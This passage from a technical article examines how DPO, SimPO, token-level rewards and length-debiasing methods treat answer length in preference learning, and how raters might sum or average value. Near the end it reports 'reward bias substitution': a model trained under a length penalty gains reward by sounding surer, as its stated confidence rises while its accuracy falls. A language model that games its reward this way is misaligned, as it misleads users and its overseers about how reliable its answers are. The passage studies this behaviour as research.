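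The comparisons of brief and detailed answers can't show whether raters add up the value of an answer's content or average it, because the added detail may have been as good as the rest. A researcher could learn more by adding a true but minor point to an excellent answer, so that it contains more useful content but its average quality falls. A rater who adds should like the longer version at least as well, if the extra sentence takes almost no effort to read. A rater who averages should like it less, as people did when some merely pleasant years were added to a wonderful life.

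## Training methods that sum, average or correct for length

A reward model that gives each answer a single score doesn't need a rule for combining values across tokens. But several newer methods for training language models work token by token, so their designers had to choose again between summing and averaging. Other methods kept the single score and tried to remove the effect of length from it.

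### A sum in DPO, an average in SimPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, known as the reference model. The implied reward of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

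The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum of the per-token log ratios equals the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole answer. DPO uses these rewards as the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and divided by length:

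$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They also required the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the model being trained gives each a probability of 0.55 while the reference model gives each 0.50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO score is $0.1 \times 100 \times \ln 1.1$, or 0.95. An answer of 200 such tokens scores 1.91, so DPO predicts that a rater will prefer it to the shorter one 72% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the SimPO score is $2 \ln 0.55$, or −1.20, for both answers.

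The reference model also sets a zero point. If the model in training gave each token a probability of only 0.45, the DPO scores would be −1.05 and −2.11, and the longer answer would score lower. Unlike the offset of a robot's reward, this zero point can't shift freely, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.

DPO does not assume that raters add up the value of tokens. A token's probability depends on everything before it, so the model can represent any preference between whole answers, including the preferences of a rater who averages. The reward models with memory described earlier can do the same. A model trained with DPO may still extrapolate badly to answers unlike the ones people compared.

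### How DPO lengthens answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can extrapolate from a small difference in length. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of dialogues and of Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average. The implied reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers that the trained models wrote themselves.

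Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the problem comes partly from the DPO algorithm itself, not only from biased labels.

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the model is supposed to maximise. When they derived DPO again with this penalty, the score used to predict raters' choices became

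$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha \right]$$

A reward offset of $\alpha$ per token helps explain the raters' choices but is not passed on to the model. If a rater chose the longer answer, the offset already accounts for part of that choice, so the model learns less from it. The model learns more when the rater chose the shorter answer. The researchers set $\alpha$ by hand, so it does not measure how much raters like length.

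At the same $\beta$, the correction made answers much shorter but did not significantly change how often GPT-4 preferred them to the datasets' preferred answers. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers were equally long, the corrected models had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models that had stayed close to the reference model.

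*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) later reported less favourable results for this correction. It applied the correction and a simple length penalty to iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains on comparisons of the model's newest answers. Both shortened answers only to a limited extent, and less than the paper's own method did.

### What averaging changed

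Meng and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by removing only the division by length from SimPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates for two versions of the language model Mistral. These rates estimate how often an AI judge would prefer a model's answers if length made no difference. The last column is the correlation between an answer's length and the average log-probability that the trained model gives it.

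| Method | Win rate, Mistral-Base | Win rate, Mistral-Instruct | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 0.34 |
| SimPO with a sum | 11.9% | 19.1% | 0.82 |

Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them without a reference model puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues explain that when raters prefer the longer answer, training has to inflate the probability of long text to overcome this disadvantage, and the model ends up writing long, repetitive answers. DPO's sum doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from each token's.

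Averaging made SimPO's answers up to 25% shorter than summing did, but they were still longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups, by up to 26% on one set of questions.

These results don't show that people judge by averaging. Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to the quantity that guides a language model when it generates text, and SimPO averages how predictable the tokens are rather than how good they are. In all four set-ups, AI models, not people, judged which answers were better. People voted on one SimPO model in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th and the model it started from ranked 36th, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging from that of the rest of the training.

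### Rewards for tokens and segments of text

In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for every token from rankings of whole texts, so they needed a rule for combining token rewards. They argue that summing suits tasks where a robot learns to stand or walk for as long as possible, but not tasks such as summarisation, where a longer text isn't necessarily better. Their token rewards lay between 0 and 1, so adding a token could never lower the sum.

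The argument for summing rewards in robotics applies to tasks like CartPole, but not to MountainCar, where the agent should finish quickly. The argument against summing rewards in text depends on their range. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 in effect adds a constant to each token's reward so that none is negative. If rewards could be negative, padding could lower the total.

Yang and colleagues tried the average and two other rules. The soft maximum is meant to let a few key tokens decide the score of a text with $T$ tokens:

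$$C\beta \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{r_t/\beta}$$

Here $C$ is the average length of the texts being ranked, so it doesn't affect their order. The soft minimum replaces $\beta$ with $-\beta$, and the paper describes it as unaffected by differences in length.

The published formula contradicts this. If every token earns $r$, the soft maximum is $C(r + \beta \log T)$ and the soft minimum is $C(r - \beta \log T)$. With the paper's value of $\beta = 2$, doubling the length changes either score by $1.39C$, while replacing the worst possible tokens with the best changes it by only $C$. So the soft maximum is roughly an average with a large bonus for length, and the soft minimum is roughly an average with a large penalty for length.

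The table shows how well models trained with each rule summarised two sets of news articles. The scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Rule | Effect of more tokens of the same quality | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | Score falls | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Sum | Score rises | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft maximum | Score rises | 39.98 | 32.50 |

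The two rules that favour length did worst, but the average beat the sum by less than half a point. An automatic measure supplied the rankings, so the result isn't evidence about raters. The experiment also limited the harm a sum could do, because the token rewards only set how much weight each word of a reference summary had in training. The model couldn't increase its reward by writing more.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider a token too small a unit to reward and a whole answer too large. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, they assign a reward to each short stretch of text that is complete in meaning. The choice of unit affects both sums and averages. If an answer consists of a 30-token explanation of quality 1 and a 5-token pleasantry of quality 0, its average quality is 0.86 per token but only 0.5 per segment. A sum over segments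 counts complete points instead of words, which seems closer to how a person adds up the useful content of an answer.

Yin and colleagues also standardise rewards differently depending on where they occur in the answer. Because the amount subtracted from each reward varies with position, the effect of length can depend on this step as well as on the rule for combining rewards.

### Taking length out of a finished score

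Other researchers keep a single score for each answer and try to make it independent of length. One way is to balance the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often at every difference in length. ODIN, a type of reward model, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score before training the language model.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on the WebGPT comparisons. Their own method keeps both scores and uses the question to decide how much the length score counts. The last two columns of the table show how often each reward model disagreed with people's choices.

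| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Question-dependent weight | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing and ODIN reduced errors when people had chosen the shorter answer but more than doubled them when people had chosen the longer one, and overall accuracy fell. People chose the longer answer about 56% of the time in WebGPT, so always picking the longer answer would have been nearly as accurate as ODIN.

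Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a correction is harmful, because accuracy here means agreement with the raters. If raters wrongly favour long answers, a reward model that avoids their mistake will agree with them less. Bu and colleagues therefore trained a language model on each reward and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a model trained on the uncorrected reward. The model trained with balanced data won 25% of the comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers were on average less than half as long as the uncorrected model's, and much shorter than they were before this training. The ODIN model won 28% and lost 31%, and the model with the question-dependent weight won 37% and lost 28%. Balancing seems to have overcorrected for length, although GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers.

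The question-dependent weight did not always improve accuracy. It was slightly less accurate than the uncorrected reward model on Stack Exchange data, and also when training started from either of two other language models. It still beat balancing and ODIN in each case.

Regression can correct a reward model after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) removes the part of the reward that length predicts and reports consistent gains in length-controlled win rates. The correction takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues fit a curve to the bias because some earlier corrections assumed that reward changes linearly with length.

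Lamparth and colleagues retested the post-hoc calibration on five reward models. When they pooled answers to many questions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newest models gave shorter answers higher rewards after calibration, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The pooled figure mixes questions that need long answers with questions that don't. A language model in training chooses between answers to the same question, so the correlation within a question matters more than the pooled one.

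A fixed length penalty would worsen the reward models that penalise wordy correct answers, because they need the opposite correction. Fein and colleagues used one method to correct length bias in both directions. They recorded a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise versions of the same correct solutions, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This narrowed the accuracy gap between wordy and concise answers without reducing accuracy on concise ones.

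Liu and colleagues instead edit the final layer of the reward model, and choose which features to correct for each new set of answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points on their test set of Arena votes that went against the favoured style. The test can't reveal overcorrection because it leaves out pairs in which people chose the answer with that style. Liu and colleagues also trained language models on an edited reward, which reduced wordiness while an AI judge rated the quality of the answers about the same.

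### When a length penalty causes a new problem

Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty for every 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

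Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers, so the model can gain reward by sounding surer instead of writing more. They call this reward bias substitution. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but the loss of accuracy could have another cause, since a model that writes less may leave out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

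They also prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The tester has to examine the answers a model produces when optimising the corrected reward, and measure features other than length. None of the 30 papers on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

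### Matching the method to the rater

The table compares the assumptions behind the main methods. A cue here means a sign of effort or quality.

| Method | What it assumes about raters | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step or token rewards | Each part adds its own value | Raters who sum |
| Average of step or token rewards, including SimPO | Length has no effect of its own | Raters who average |
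| DPO | They compare whole answers by any consistent score | All three, for answers like those compared |
| Fixed penalty, including Park and colleagues' correction | They overvalue each token by about the same amount | Raters who use length as a cue to a steady degree |
| Balanced data, or a discarded length score | Their preference for length is a mistake | Raters who use length as a misleading cue |
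| Question-dependent length weight | Their preference for length is legitimate and varies with the question | Raters who sum useful content |

It is hard to tell which of these corrections is right, because people who add up useful facts and people who are merely impressed by length both tend to choose longer answers. The corrections in the fourth and fifth rows would remove something valuable to the first group.

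A theoretical result by Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, has the same limitation. They prove that a program can separate quality from an observed cue such as length if the cue varies enough. But they define quality as whatever is statistically independent of the cue, so the program would discard good coverage of a topic if coverage tends to increase with length. In the case where nobody has identified the cue, their program uses what all raters have in common, so it would count a preference for length as quality if every rater shared it.

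Better data could distinguish the two kinds of rater. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) trains a reward model to disregard wordiness, using pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. Asking people to choose between the same pairs would show whether they disregard wordiness too.

Because users sometimes ask for a response of a certain length, *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* proposes a reward model that treats the requested length separately from people's preferences about content.

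### A learned weight on length for trajectories

For robots and other agents, a program could estimate how raters treat length instead of assuming it. The weighted average of mean and total used earlier needs one more term:

$$S(\sigma) = (1-w)\,\bar R(\sigma) + w\,R(\sigma) + d\,|\sigma|$$

The weight $w$ is 0 for a rater who averages and 1 for a rater who sums. The number $d$ is what each extra step adds regardless of its quality, so it is above zero for a rater who uses length as a cue. If two clips have the same reward $m$ per step and lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$, the difference between their scores is

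$$(wm + d)(n_1 - n_2)$$

So $w$ is above zero if raters' preference for the longer clip grows with the robot's skill, and zero if it doesn't.

Finding $d$ is harder, because its effect on choices can't be distinguished from that of a reward offset. Adding $c$ to every reward raises the score by $wc$ per step, apart from a constant that cancels, so an offset of $d/w$ has the same effect as the cue. When $w$ is small, even a weak cue looks like a large offset. If $w$ is 8%, the rough estimate from the graph experiment, and $d = 0.008$, the cue alone would make a rater choose the 50-step walking clip over the 25-step one only 55% of the time. But a program that left out $d$ would have to add 0.1 to every reward to fit those choices, which is as large as the reward for a step of good walking. A step of stumbling with a reward of −0.05 would then get +0.05.

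To measure $d$, researchers need clips in which everyone agrees that each step has no value. For example, they could tell raters that a robot is switched off and that nobody is waiting for it. Any preference between a long and a short clip of that robot would then come from length alone.

The experiment proposed earlier would supply pairs that differ only in length, but researchers also need pairs that differ only in skill, at several lengths. When both clips have $n$ steps, the difference between their scores is $(1 - w + wn)(m_1 - m_2)$. Raters who sum should therefore choose more decisively when both clips are longer. This pattern alone wouldn't prove that they sum, since longer clips may also be easier to judge. Padding short clips with an absorbing state can't replace these data, because it sets the value of the time after an episode ends but not the weight that raters give to the steps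 before.

Because raters differ, researchers should estimate $w$ and $d$ separately for each rater who has made enough choices. The screen layout and the question should also stay the same throughout.

The agent can then train on the sum of the learned rewards. If the designers consider the liking for length a mistake, they can leave out $d$. If $w$ is close to zero, the comparisons contain almost no information about the offset. The designers would then have to ask raters about it directly, for example by showing them a robot at different levels of skill and asking at which level they would rather switch it off.
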